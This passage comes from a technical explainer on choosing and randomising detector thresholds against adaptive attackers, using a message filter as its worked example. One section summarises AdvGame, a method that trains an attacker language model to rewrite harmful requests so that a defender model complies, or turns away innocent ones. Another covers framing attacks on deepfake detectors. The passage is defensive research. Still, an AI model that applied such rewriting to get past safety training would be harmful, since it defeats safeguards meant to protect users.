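The defender can do better by announcing a policy. If the filter runs the strict threshold slightly less than half the time, attackers gain slightly more from rewording than from disguising, so they all reword. With s = 0.49, the defender loses 0.45 − 0.15 × 0.49, or about 0.377. The loss approaches 0.375 as s approaches one half.

No announced policy can bring the defender's real loss below 0.375 if attackers respond well. The auxiliary game's value is 0.375, so such attackers get at least that much in it under any policy. The defender's real loss equals the attackers' auxiliary payoff plus what they spent on disguises, which can't be negative.

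At exactly one half, attackers are indifferent between rewording and disguising, but the defender loses 0.375 if they reword and 0.425 if they disguise. A common convention in the theory of these games is to assume that indifferent attackers choose the option that is better for the defender, which ensures that a best policy exists. Without that convention, there may be only policies whose losses get closer and closer to a limit that none of them reaches, and Lin and colleagues construct such a case. In practice, the defender can choose a policy close to the tie, on the side where attackers prefer to reword.

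How high the defender should set s depends on how well they know the attackers' costs. At s = 0.49, disguising raises the bypass rate by 0.047 compared with rewording, so attackers will reword only if a disguise costs them more than that. If it costs 0.04, they will all disguise, and the loss will be about 0.424. At s = 0.40, they will reword if a disguise costs more than 0.02, and the loss will be 0.39. Because the defender can estimate this cost only roughly, s = 0.40 looks much more sensible than s = 0.49.

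The announcement also has to be believable. Once every attacker is rewording, the defender could reduce its loss to 0.30 in the short run by always using the strict threshold, but attackers who expected this would go back to disguising. The defender therefore gains from going first only if it keeps to the announced policy and attackers can see that it does. Bhargav and colleagues treat the leader-follower and Nash solutions as equivalent, but in their setting neither side can observe and respond to the other's strategy, so the defender cannot make such a commitment.

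Lin and colleagues prove that if an indifferent attacker chooses the option best for the defender, the defender does at least as well by announcing its best mixed strategy as it would in a Nash equilibrium. The defender can always announce its equilibrium mixture. Every strategy the attacker used in equilibrium is still a best response to that mixture, and the one best for the defender gives it at least its equilibrium payoff, which is an average over those strategies. This holds even when the two sides' payoffs are largely unrelated.

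The defender's gain from going first is also limited. The attacker and defender value the same target differently, but suppose the difference in payoff between a detected and an undetected attack is always, say, twice as large for the defender as for the attacker. Then the defender's payoff plus twice the attacker's is a number C(a), which depends on the attack but not on the defence. The defender's gain is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of C(a). If C(a) is zero for every attack, the game is zero-sum apart from a change of units, and the defender gains nothing by going first.

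The same reasoning works for the message filter, where C(a) is minus the cost of the strategy. The costs range from 0 to 0.05, so the defender can gain at most 0.05 by announcing a policy. The actual gain is 0.025, which equals the cost of the attackers' disguises in equilibrium.

The study's numerical checks of these relations all passed, which is good evidence that the algebra is correct. But the checks cover only three small constructed networks, one for each kind of payoff, so they provide very little evidence about how much a real defender would gain. Lin and colleagues also treat false alarms as a constraint on every defence, so their results don't test the argument about the false-positive burden.

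### Harms and gains that don't match

So far, every difference between the players' payoffs has depended on the threshold alone or on the attack alone. The zero-sum assumption becomes a problem when a difference depends on both.

The previous section considered disguised scams that took half as much money as plain ones, which reduced the losses in the disguised row to 0.37, 0.195 and 0.185. If attackers keep the money, their gains from disguised scams also fall by half, and the game is still equivalent to a zero-sum one. But if a client pays them a fixed fee for every success, a successful disguised scam earns them as much as a plain one while harming the defender half as much. This mismatch grows with the number of disguised scams that succeed, which depends on the threshold, so no adjustment to whole rows or columns can remove it.

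A defender who treats this game as zero-sum would use the strict threshold about 78% of the time and lose at most 0.332. A defender who knew about the fixed fee could reduce the loss to about 0.25 by using the strict threshold slightly more than a third of the time and the medium one otherwise. Attackers would then choose disguises, the less harmful attack, because disguises would bypass the filter slightly more often.

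(A mismatch is harmless if the defender suffers it whether or not the filter flags the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues can allow for different harms and gains for this reason, but they acknowledge that their model doesn't fit a filter whose users never see the spam it blocks.)

### More than one kind of attacker

Attackers also differ from each other. Suppose 60% of the attacks on the filter come from people who can't produce disguised messages. If each kind of attacker gains in proportion to the harm they do, a larger matrix can still model the contest as zero-sum. Each row specifies what every kind of attacker does, such as "skilled attackers disguise and unskilled ones reword". If skilled attackers have three strategies and unskilled ones have two, the matrix has six rows, and each added group multiplies that number by its own number of strategies.

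In this example the extra work is worthwhile. At the strict threshold, skilled attackers cause a loss of 0.50 by disguising and unskilled ones cause 0.30 by rewording, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.38. Against the same strategies, the defender would lose 0.41 at the medium threshold and 0.51 at the lenient one. The defender should therefore always use the strict threshold instead of mixing, and loses less than the 0.40 given by the original matrix.

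However, the defender has to know the proportions. If it turned out that every attacker could disguise messages, the loss would be 0.50. The larger matrix also doesn't make the game zero-sum if some group's gains are not proportional to the harm it does.

### Attackers who want false alarms

The proof that false alarms don't matter assumed that f depends only on the threshold, but some attackers cause false alarms on purpose. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors of AI-generated political video against two kinds of manipulation: evasion, which alters a fake so that the detector accepts it as real, and framing, which alters real footage so that the detector flags it as fake. A politician could use framing to discredit a genuine but embarrassing recording.

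Four published detectors flagged nearly every framed clip after changes of at most one step on the 255-step scale of pixel brightness. The researchers' own detector, which they trained on attacks in both directions, did far better. Its false-alarm rate rose from 8% to 14% under changes twice as large.

The overall false-positive rate also depends on how much of the real footage attackers have framed. If a detector flags 10% of ordinary clips and all framed ones, and attackers frame one real clip in ten, it flags 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 100% = 19% of real clips. With λ = 2, the burden rises from 0.20 to 0.38. Measuring the false-positive rate only on ordinary footage would miss this increase.

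Including framing requires matrix rows with their own false-positive rates, so the loss becomes b(a, t) + λ f(a, t). If attackers value each false alarm exactly as much as the defender dislikes it, the game is literally zero-sum. If they value it more or less, or cause false alarms only as a side effect, the game is generally no longer equivalent to a zero-sum one.

Framing also changes which thresholds look safe. Cakiroglu and colleagues observe that a clip keeps its label when its score is further from the threshold than an attacker can move it. Lowering the threshold widens this margin for fakes and narrows it for real clips. A defender who worries only about evasion therefore has a reason to set a low threshold, but doing so makes it easier to frame real footage as fake. Testing a detector against evasion alone would not reveal this problem.

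### The objection from language-model safety

Researchers who train AI systems against simulated attackers have argued more broadly against zero-sum models. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train two language models together with a method called AdvGame. The attacker model rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. The defender model should answer the harmless ones helpfully and steer the harmful ones towards something safe.

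In a zero-sum version, the attacker would earn a reward whenever the defender responded badly. Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's job too easy. If the attacker confuses the defender into writing gibberish, the response is neither helpful nor a good way of declining, so the attacker wins. No real attacker wants gibberish. The simulated one would nevertheless learn to produce it, and the defender would get little practice against the attacks that matter. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting a useful answer to a harmful request, or for getting the defender to turn away an innocent one. (The second of these is a deliberate false alarm.)

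AdvGame's results are good, but they don't isolate the effect of dropping the zero-sum assumption. With the language model Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, 31.6% of a standard set of adversarial prompts produced harmful behaviour before training. This fell to 16.8% after training with an earlier zero-sum method, Self-RedTeam, and to 4.7% with the main version of AdvGame. But Self-RedTeam also uses a single model as both attacker and defender, and it scores responses individually, while AdvGame compares them in pairs. A version of AdvGame that scores responses individually, as Self-RedTeam does, got 14.9%. On this benchmark, at least, most of the improvement over Self-RedTeam seems to come from something other than the change in payoffs.

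The argument about gibberish is still convincing. It applies whenever the defender's loss includes something that attackers can cause but don't want. The message filter mostly avoids the problem, because a disguised scam too garbled to fool anybody doesn't count towards the bypass rate. The argument would apply much more strongly to a defender who counted every unflagged attack as a loss.

### Zero-sum as insurance

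The zero-sum model can also be defended without assuming that it describes attackers accurately. The defender can choose a policy to minimise max_a Σ_t y_t L(a, t), the worst expected loss over the listed strategies. Because this calculation uses only the defender's losses, the resulting limit on expected loss holds whether attackers want money, attention or revenge.

The usual objection to the zero-sum assumption is that it is too pessimistic, and Dritsoula and colleagues raise it against earlier work on classifiers. In the fixed-fee example, the cautious policy loses at most 0.332, while the policy designed for attackers on a fixed fee loses about 0.25 if that assumption is right. If attackers actually keep what they steal, they will reword instead, and the second policy will lose about 0.40. Using the less cautious policy therefore risks about 0.07 to gain about 0.08, which is worthwhile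 only if the defender is nearly 50% confident or more that attackers are on a fixed fee. Most defenders don't know enough about who is attacking them and why to be that confident.

The guarantee on the defender's loss holds only if the defender solves the original matrix, which leaves out the attackers' costs. In the example with costly disguises, the solution to the auxiliary game is to use the strict threshold half the time, and an attacker who disguises regardless of the cost then inflicts a loss of 0.425. Solving the original matrix keeps the loss to 0.40 against all three strategies. A defender who doesn't trust the estimate of the attackers' costs should therefore use the original matrix.

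## How is the minimax threshold computed?

A defender who wants one fixed threshold can find the best one by reading down the columns of the payoff matrix. Finding the best mixture of thresholds takes a little algebra for a small matrix and a linear program for a larger one. The table repeats the message filter's matrix, with the largest loss in each column and the smallest in each row:

| Defender's loss | Strict | Medium | Lenient | Row minimum |
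|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| Reworded | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Disguised | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| **Column maximum** | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.81 | |

### The best single threshold

Each column maximum is the defender's loss at that column's threshold when attackers know the threshold and choose their best response. The minimax threshold is the one with the smallest column maximum. Here it is the medium threshold, which keeps the loss at or below 0.45 whichever of the three strategies attackers use.

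Likewise, the minimum of each row is the loss attackers can guarantee with that strategy. If they always disguised their messages and the defender knew it, the defender would choose the medium threshold and lose 0.35. The other two rows guarantee attackers less, so 0.35 is the most they can force with a single strategy.

When the two figures are equal, the matrix has a saddle point, a cell that is the largest in its column and the smallest in its row. Neither player gains by moving away from that cell, so neither needs to mix. The larger matrix for skilled and unskilled attackers has a saddle point at 0.38, so the defender there should always use the strict threshold. The matrix above has no saddle point because 0.35 is less than 0.45. If the defender starts at medium, attackers reword, the defender moves to strict, attackers disguise, and the defender goes back to medium.

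### Removing dominated choices

The value of the game must lie between 0.35 and 0.45. Before calculating it, the defender can shrink the matrix by removing dominated choices. A choice is dominated if another choice gives a better result no matter what the opponent does.

The medium threshold has a lower loss than the lenient one in all three rows, so the defender can drop lenient. With that column gone, rewording does more damage than a plain attack in both remaining columns (0.30 against 0.26, and 0.45 against 0.34), so attackers can drop plain attacks. They couldn't have done so earlier, because plain attacks do the most damage at the lenient threshold. Each removal can make another one possible, so it is worth going back over the matrix until nothing changes. Four cells remain:

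| Defender's loss | Strict | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Disguised | 0.50 | 0.35 |

A mixture of thresholds can also dominate a threshold that no single alternative dominates. Suppose the filter had a fourth threshold with losses of 0.32, 0.40 and 0.45 against plain, reworded and disguised attacks. Neither strict nor medium dominates it, because strict has a higher loss against disguised attacks and medium has a higher loss against reworded ones. Choosing between strict and medium with equal probability gives expected losses of 0.30, 0.375 and 0.425, which are lower against every attack, so the defender can ignore the fourth threshold.

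Removing a threshold from the matrix can depend on a small difference in losses. Medium's loss against disguised attacks is only 0.01 lower than lenient's, which is well within the error of most measurements. If lenient's true loss there were 0.34, lenient would have to stay in the matrix. The solution would still be the same, for a reason that can be explained once the attackers' mixture is known.

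### Solving the rest by hand

Let the defender use the strict threshold with probability s and medium otherwise. The expected losses are

reworded: 0.30s + 0.45(1 − s) = 0.45 − 0.15s

disguised: 0.50s + 0.35(1 − s) = 0.35 + 0.15s

Attackers will choose whichever loss is larger. Raising s lowers the first loss and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at s = 1/3, where both losses are 0.40.

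Suppose the attacker chooses rewording with probability r and disguise with probability 1 − r. The defender's expected loss is then 0.50 − 0.20r at the strict threshold and 0.35 + 0.10r at the medium threshold. These are equal at r = 1/2, where both are again 0.40.

The choices that dropped out still need checking. A plain attack against the defender's mixture causes a loss of 0.26 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3, or about 0.31, so attackers wouldn't use it. The lenient threshold has an average loss of (0.61 + 0.36)/2 = 0.485 against the attackers' mixture, so the defender wouldn't use it. The average would still be 0.475 if the threshold's loss against disguised attacks were 0.34 instead of 0.36, so the narrow margin doesn't matter.

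The value of the game is therefore 0.40. The exploitability of this pair of mixtures, the most either player could gain by departing from it, is zero. Mixing lowers the defender's worst-case expected loss from 0.45 to 0.40, equivalent to missing five fewer attacks in every hundred. This result does not settle whether a real filter should draw its threshold at random.

### The defender's linear program

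Equalising two rows is easy once the defender knows which two. With 20 strategies and 100 thresholds, guessing the support, meaning the choices that each side uses with positive probability, becomes hopeless. Linear programming finds it automatically. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns here are the probabilities y_S, y_M and y_L of the three thresholds and a number v:

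minimise v, subject to

0.26 y_S + 0.34 y_M + 0.81 y_L ≤ v (plain)

0.30 y_S + 0.45 y_M + 0.61 y_L ≤ v (reworded)

0.50 y_S + 0.35 y_M + 0.36 y_L ≤ v (disguised)

y_S + y_M + y_L = 1, and y_S, y_M, y_L ≥ 0.

Each of the first three lines keeps the expected loss from one strategy at or below v, so minimising v minimises the largest of the three expected losses. For any payoff matrix, the program minimises v subject to Σ_t y_t L(a, t) ≤ v for every strategy a, where the y_t are probabilities that add up to 1. If every y_t also had to be 0 or 1, the solution would be the minimax threshold.

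The solution is y_S = 1/3, y_M = 2/3, y_L = 0 and v = 0.40. The reworded and disguised constraints hold with equality, while the plain one holds with strict inequality. Šilhavý (2019) explains this pattern in *Using Double Oracle Algorithm for Classification of Adversarial Actions*: every choice in the support of a best response must have the same expected payoff, because a player would drop any that did worse.

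If the matrix has m rows, one for each evasion strategy, the program has an optimal policy that uses at most m thresholds, however many the defender lists. With three evasion strategies, for example, the defender never needs to mix more than three thresholds.

### What the dual gives

Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. In this case the unknowns are the attackers' probabilities x_P, x_R and x_D and a number w:

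maximise w, subject to

0.26 x_P + 0.30 x_R + 0.50 x_D ≥ w (strict)

0.34 x_P + 0.45 x_R + 0.35 x_D ≥ w (medium)

0.81 x_P + 0.61 x_R + 0.36 x_D ≥ w (lenient)

x_P + x_R + x_D = 1, and x_P, x_R, x_D ≥ 0.

The attackers look for the mixture that causes the largest loss w when the defender responds with the best threshold. The solution is x_P = 0, x_R = x_D = 1/2 and w = 0.40.

For any mixture of attacks, the defender's smallest expected loss over the thresholds is a lower bound on the value of the game, and any threshold policy's largest expected loss over the attack strategies is an upper bound. By linear programming duality, the best lower and upper bounds are equal, which is the minimax theorem again. A defender can therefore check someone else's solution without solving the game, by computing the bound from each mixture and seeing whether the two are equal.

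The dual probabilities also measure how much each row's losses affect the value. Adding 0.01 to every loss in the reworded row raises the value by 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005, while adding it to the plain row changes nothing. This holds only for changes small enough to leave the support unchanged.

### A cap on false positives

A defender can cap false positives instead of penalizing them. The matrix then contains only bypass rates, and the defender adds the constraint Σ_t y_t f(t) ≤ F, where F is the highest acceptable average false-positive rate. Šilhavý uses this version in his experiments. He also considers adding a penalty to the objective, with a weight like λ, but rejects this because the weight is hard to choose without tests or a good knowledge of the problem.

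With a single threshold, lowering the cap from 2% to 1.9% forced the message filter to switch from medium to lenient. If the cap applies to the average instead, the filter can run at medium about 93% of the time and at lenient the rest. The highest bypass rate is then about 42%, slightly above the 41% at a cap of 2%. This doesn't help a team that can review only a fixed number of alarms each day, because the filter would exceed the cap on every day it ran at medium.

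### Fictitious play

Linear programming is enough for most threshold problems, but *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) lists cases where it isn't. The game matrix may be too large or unknown to the player. The opponent may also not be fully adversarial, so the minimax policy gives up an easy gain. Several methods instead approach the solution step by step.

In fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s, each player in every round chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past moves. In Dalvi and colleagues' simulation, the spammer and filter responded only to each other's latest move, and their strategies cycled. Players in fictitious play also keep switching strategies, but the long-run frequencies of those strategies settle down.

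Suppose the message filter uses the strict threshold against plain attacks in the first round, and attackers choose rewording whenever it is as good as disguising. After 10 rounds, the defender has used the strict threshold twice and the medium one eight times. With that mixture, the defender loses at most 0.42. The attackers have used one plain attack, four reworded and five disguised, a mixture that guarantees them at least 0.389. After 100 rounds, the defender has used the strict threshold 39% of the time, the most the defender can lose is about 0.409, and the attackers are guaranteed about 0.398.

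The method can be run in a spreadsheet, and the bounds show at every stage how far off the answer could be. But it converges slowly, because the runs of identical choices get longer as the history grows. The defender's share of strict was 20% after 10 rounds and 39% after 100, while the correct share is 33%. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, say that fictitious play reaches optimal solutions in the limit in various cases, but this doesn't tell a defender when to stop.

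### Multiplicative weights

The multiplicative weights method is a softer version of fictitious play. The defender never switches completely from one threshold to another. Each threshold has a weight, and the defender uses the thresholds in proportion to their weights. In each round, attackers choose the best response to that mixture, and the defender multiplies each threshold's weight by

1 − η × (its loss against that attack),

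where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning.

With equal weights, the attackers' best response to the message filter is a plain attack, which causes an average loss of 0.47. If η = 0.1, the weights become 0.974 for strict, 0.966 for medium and 0.919 for lenient, so the defender uses these settings 34.1%, 33.8% and 32.1% of the time in the next round. Lenient loses the most weight because it did worst. The defender's final mixture is the average of its mixtures over all the rounds, and the attackers' final mixture is how often they used each strategy.

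Unlike fictitious play, this method comes with an explicit error bound. Arora and colleagues prove that, if all losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is at most 1/2, the defender's total loss over T rounds exceeds that of any fixed policy by at most ηT + (ln n)/η, where n is the number of thresholds. Dividing by T gives an average excess of at most

η + (ln n)/(ηT).

A larger η makes the first term larger and the second smaller. To get within ε of the value, the defender can set η = ε/2 and run T = 4 ln n/ε² rounds, which makes each term ε/2.

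For three thresholds and an error of 0.01, the bound is about 44,000 rounds, which is far too many for a problem that takes a few lines of algebra. But for 1,000 thresholds it is only about 276,000, because the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n. Precision has a larger effect, since halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by four. Freund and Schapire's version has a slightly different update and an error of at most √(2 ln n/T) + (ln n)/T, which halves the first figure to about 22,000. These are worst-case limits, and the method usually gets close much sooner.

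If λ is large enough to push some losses above 1, the defender has to rescale the matrix first. Bhargav and colleagues note that this leaves the equilibrium strategies unchanged and scales the error by the range of the original payoffs. Rescaling can also reduce the number of rounds needed. The filter's losses run from 0.26 to 0.81, a range of 0.55, so an error of 0.01 in the original losses becomes about 0.018 when they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This lowers the first bound to about 13,000 rounds.

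The method can also run without the matrix, using only the loss that each threshold would have had in each round. If the filter records every score, the defender can compute most of these losses afterwards, but can't count attacks that nobody noticed. Freund and Schapire's bound holds whatever the opponent does, so if attackers make little effort, the defender still does almost as well as the best fixed policy against the attacks they actually sent.

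### Double oracle

The double-oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, applied to planning a robot's route past hidden sensors, avoids most of the matrix. It starts with a few choices for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game by linear programming.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture among all the choices in the full game.
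3. Add those responses to the small game, and stop when neither player gains from them.

Step 2 also gives bounds. The attackers' best response to the defender's mixture gives an upper bound on the value, and the defender's best response to the attackers' mixture gives a lower one. For the message filter, starting from plain attacks and the medium threshold, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Small game | Solution | Best responses in the full game | Bounds |
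|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain; medium | Plain; medium | Reworded; strict | 0.26 to 0.45 |
| 2 | Plain, reworded; strict, medium | Reworded; strict | Disguised; strict | 0.30 to 0.50 |
| 3 | All three attacks; strict, medium | The mixtures found above | No gain for either | 0.40 to 0.40 |

The lenient threshold never enters the small game. The gap between the bounds grew from 0.19 to 0.20 in the second round before closing. *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Adam, Horčík and colleagues, 2020) points out that the gap can grow even in finite games, so a defender should keep the best bounds found so far and not stop just because one round widened the gap.

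The method always finishes on a finite game, since every round before the last adds at least one new choice. McMahan and colleagues found that oracle methods were at least ten times faster on their route-planning problem than solving the full linear program. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, say that tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough even in very large games, but they also construct games where the method has to add nearly every choice.

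In one such game, two players each choose a number, and the player with the bigger number wins 1 point, or 2 if it is bigger by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the largest number allowed. But the best response to an opponent who has used numbers up to 10 is never more than 11, so the largest number on the list rises by only one at a time. A short set of rules can describe such a game with a million numbers, and from a random start the method would typically need hundreds of thousands of rounds.

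A threshold game could be similarly slow to solve. If attackers can score just below any threshold, the defender's best reply is to lower the threshold by one small step, and attackers then lower their scores by one step too. Starting with thresholds spread over the whole range, instead of a single threshold, should avoid most of these steps.

### Choosing a method

For a single threshold, the defender should nearly always build the whole matrix and use linear programming. The defender runs a batch of test attacks and records each one's score and whether it would have worked. Those records give the bypass rate at every threshold, so adding columns takes almost no extra work. Adding rows takes more because each needs its own batch of attacks.

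The other methods are useful when there are many combinations of choices. A defender with ten detectors, each with four possible thresholds, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Bhargav and colleagues consider ten sensors that can each point in four directions, which gives the same number. Their version of multiplicative weights needs only 40 weights, one for each direction of each sensor, because their payoffs are sums over the sensors. Detectors often miss the same attacks, so the defender's loss is seldom a simple sum over the detectors. Double oracle therefore looks like the better choice for detectors if there is a quick way to find best responses.

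### Thresholds on a continuous scale

So far the defender has chosen a threshold from a list, but scores and thresholds can be any number. A game with infinitely many choices need not have an equilibrium. Glicksberg's theorem, in the form that Adam and colleagues use, guarantees one if both players' sets of choices are compact and the payoff is continuous. For a threshold, compact means that the range is bounded and includes its endpoints, such as all the numbers from 0 to 100. Continuous means that a small enough change in either player's choice makes only a small change in the payoff. The equilibrium may mix over infinitely many choices.

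Threshold games can easily break the second condition. Šilhavý gives the example of an attacker who copies up to 10 gigabytes of data out of a network. The attacker gains the amount copied if it is below the threshold, and nothing otherwise. If the threshold is 5 gigabytes, the attacker gains more by copying 4.99 than 4.9 but gains nothing at exactly 5, so there is no best amount to copy.

An equilibrium can exist even when the condition fails. We can measure both the amount copied, x, and the threshold, t, as fractions of 10 gigabytes and add a false-positive burden of 1 − t to the example. Attackers facing any single threshold then copy slightly less than t, so the defender's loss approaches t + (1 − t) = 1 whatever the value of t.

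The defender does much better by randomizing the threshold t. The best policy sets t = 1 with probability 1/e, about 37%, and otherwise draws t from between 1/e and 1 with density 1/(et²). An attack of size x in that range goes unflagged with probability 1/(ex), so every such attack has the same expected gain, x × 1/(ex) = 1/e. Smaller attacks gain less. The average burden is 1 − 2/e, so the total loss is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. The attacker can force the same loss by drawing x from the same range with density 1/x, so the two strategies form an equilibrium even though the payoff is discontinuous.

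A more general version of the theorem explains part of this. Under it, the game still has a value if the payoff at each jump is no higher than the payoffs just beside it. This holds here because an attack that scores exactly at the threshold fails. The defender then has an optimal policy, but attackers may only have policies that get arbitrarily close to optimal.

The jump also comes from assuming that attackers control their scores exactly. Each row of the message filter's matrix covers many messages with different scores, so the bypass rate changes gradually as the threshold moves.

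### How many thresholds to list

To compute a solution, the defender usually replaces the continuous scale with a finite list of thresholds. Šilhavý warns that a finer list doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer when payoffs can jump. Lisý and colleagues' bound of 2Δ has the same weakness, because it requires the loss to change by at most Δ between neighbouring thresholds, and a jump can keep Δ large however fine the list is.

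A one-sided argument gets round this. Take any policy on the continuous scale and replace each threshold with the next stricter one on the list. A stricter threshold never lets more attacks through, so the only possible increase in loss is in the false-positive burden. The error is therefore at most

λ × (the largest difference in false-positive rate between neighbouring listed thresholds).

With λ = 2, spacing thresholds half a percentage point apart in false-positive rate keeps the error within 0.01. Thresholds that flag more than 22.5% of innocent messages can be excluded because their burden alone exceeds medium's worst loss. That leaves 46 thresholds, with false-positive rates from zero to 22.5%, and a linear program of that size takes a fraction of a second to solve.

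The attackers' side is harder to compute because an attack may have many adjustable features, while a threshold is a single number. Šilhavý calculates that storing a grid of 100 values for each of five features would take about 200 gigabytes.

Double oracle can build the list as it goes. Adam and colleagues prove that, for a continuous game and any ε above zero, it reaches a solution within ε in finitely many rounds, using finitely many choices. In their examples it was much faster than fictitious play. Šilhavý applied the method to whole classifiers, training a new classifier in place of computing the defender's best response and using a numerical search to find the attacker's. The method converged, but its running time grew quickly with the number of features. Both responses were approximate, which weakens the bounds. If the search misses the most damaging attack, the upper bound is too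 low and the defender looks safer than it is.

### The other minimax threshold

Statisticians also use "minimax" for an older way to set a threshold, which is easy to confuse with this one. In the older game, the opponent is nature, which chooses how many of the inputs are attacks. Sanchez, in *Optimal threshold estimation for binary classifiers using game theory*, describes it for classifiers in biology, where researchers often don't know how common their target is.

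If a share q of inputs are attacks, the share that the detector gets wrong is

q × (miss rate) + (1 − q) × (false-positive rate).

The share of mistakes is a weighted average of the two error rates, so nature maximizes it by putting all the weight on the larger one. A stricter threshold lowers the miss rate and raises the false-positive rate, so the larger rate is smallest where the two are equal. At that threshold, the share of mistakes is the same for every q, and the ROC curve crosses the diagonal from the top left to the bottom right. Sanchez argues that this justifies the common practice of choosing the threshold at which a test is equally accurate for positive and negative cases.

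Nature can change the share of inputs that are attacks but not what an attack looks like. In the evasion game, that share is fixed and enters through λ, but attackers choose how to present each attack.

The two games can yield different thresholds for the same detector. Against plain attacks, the larger of the filter's two error rates is 12% at strict, 30% at medium and 80% at lenient, so the older rule selects strict. At that setting, the defender's loss against disguised attacks is 0.50, compared with 0.45 at medium.

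Equalising the error rates makes sense for a laboratory test when nobody knows how common the condition is and the samples don't change in response to the test. It suits a message filter badly because it guards against nearly every message being an attack, which no spammer can bring about, and treats the miss rate as fixed, although attackers can change it.

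## When is it worth randomising the threshold?

Randomising the threshold lowers the message filter's worst-case loss from 0.45 to 0.40. This works only because the attackers' best strategy depends on the threshold. If one evasion strategy had the highest bypass rate at every threshold, attackers would also use it against any random mix of thresholds, and the defender's loss would be an average of the entries in that strategy's row. That average can't be lower than the row's smallest entry, so the defender would do at least as well by always using the threshold for that entry.

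Mixing can therefore help only when the rows cross, so that different strategies do the most damage at different thresholds. Crossing isn't enough, though. A quick test is to take the minimax threshold, find the strategy that does the most damage there, and look along its row. If another threshold has a lower loss against that strategy, moving a little probability to it reduces the worst-case loss. If none does, the cell is a saddle point and mixing gains nothing. (When several strategies tie for the most damage, the change has to reduce the loss against all of them at once.)

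At the medium threshold, rewording is the most damaging attack. The defender loses 0.45 to it there but only 0.30 at the strict threshold, so mixing the thresholds helps. If λ were 4 instead of 2, the bypass rates would cross as before, but the defender's loss from rewording would be 0.49 at the medium threshold, 0.54 at the strict one and 0.62 at the lenient one. The defender should then always use the medium threshold.

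### A fixed threshold in between

The mixture also flags 5.3% of innocent messages, compared with 2% for the medium threshold, but it reduces the share of attacks that succeed from 41% to about 29%. A defender who is willing to flag 5.3% of innocent messages should check whether a single fixed threshold with that false-positive rate would do just as well.

A fixed threshold often does at least as well as a random one. Along an ordinary ROC curve, each extra percentage point of false positives brings a smaller increase in attacks caught. If that is true for every evasion strategy, a fixed threshold lets through no more attacks than a mixture with the same average false-positive rate, whichever strategy attackers use. For the message filter, a fixed threshold that flagged 5.3% of innocent messages would then keep the loss at or below 0.40. The filter gains from mixing partly because the example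 offers only three thresholds, so a defender should test some intermediate ones before randomising.

Randomising beats every fixed threshold only if some strategy's curve has a different shape. Suppose all attacks of one kind score 35. A fixed threshold of 40 catches none of them, but a filter that uses 30 half the time and 50 the other half catches half of them. Attackers who can control their scores have a reason to bunch them just below a threshold they know. In the earlier example of someone copying data out of a network, the attacker had perfect control over the scores, and randomising reduced the loss from 1 to about 0.63.

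### If attackers see the draw

The guarantee of 0.40 holds against attackers who know the probabilities but not the threshold the filter has drawn. If they learn the threshold before they act, they disguise their messages when it is strict and reword them when it is medium. The expected loss is then 1/3 × 0.50 + 2/3 × 0.45, or about 0.467, which is worse than always using the medium threshold.

| Policy | Innocent messages flagged | Attacks that succeed | Defender's loss |
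|---|---|---|---|
| Always medium | 2% | 41% | 0.45 |
| Mixture, draw hidden | 5.3% | 29% | 0.40 |
| Mixture, draw leaked | 5.3% | 36% | 0.467 |

In any game of this kind, randomising the threshold never beats the best fixed threshold if the attacker always sees which threshold was drawn before choosing an attack. The attacker can then inflict the largest possible loss for that threshold. The defender's expected loss is the average of these maximum losses, which is at least as large as the smallest of them, and the smallest is the loss under the best fixed threshold.

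Occasional leaks are less serious. If attackers learn the draw a share q of the time, and leaks are equally likely for either threshold, the mixture's expected loss is 0.40 + 0.067q. This stays below 0.45 as long as q is under three quarters. Changing the mixture's probabilities doesn't move that cut-off. The defender should use the same mixture when leaks are rarer than this and the medium threshold when they are more common.

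A threshold drawn each morning sits in a configuration file all day, where it could leak, and an attacker can infer it from the day's first few results. If the filter instead draws a new threshold for each message after the message arrives, there is nothing to leak in advance, although an attacker who can keep trying may eventually get a lenient draw. Drawing for each message also keeps the workload steady. With a daily draw, the filter would flag six times as many innocent messages on strict days as on medium ones.

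Attackers can also learn the policy from its results, without seeing which threshold was drawn each time. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* that if a defender can efficiently learn a fixed detection rule from examples, attackers can learn a close copy from its past decisions. Randomising between two rules limits how accurate the copy can be. The attackers' best guess is the rule the defender uses more often, which is wrong whenever the defender uses the other rule on an input where the two disagree. If the rules disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses the first with probability p, the copy's error is Δ × min(p, 1 − p). The strict and medium thresholds disagree on about 10% of messages, so the error against the one-third mixture would be about 3.3%.

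Vorobeychik and Li first weigh this error against the defender's own. If β is the weight on confusing attackers, and the two rules have error rates ε₁ and ε₂ with the second more accurate, the defender should use each rule half the time when

Δβ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂)

and should otherwise always use the more accurate one. For the message filter, both Δ and the difference in error rates are about 0.10, because nearly all the messages that score between the two thresholds are innocent. The defender should therefore randomise only if β is more than one half. The payoff matrix gives a different answer, one third strict, because it measures the damage that attackers do and not just how confused they are.

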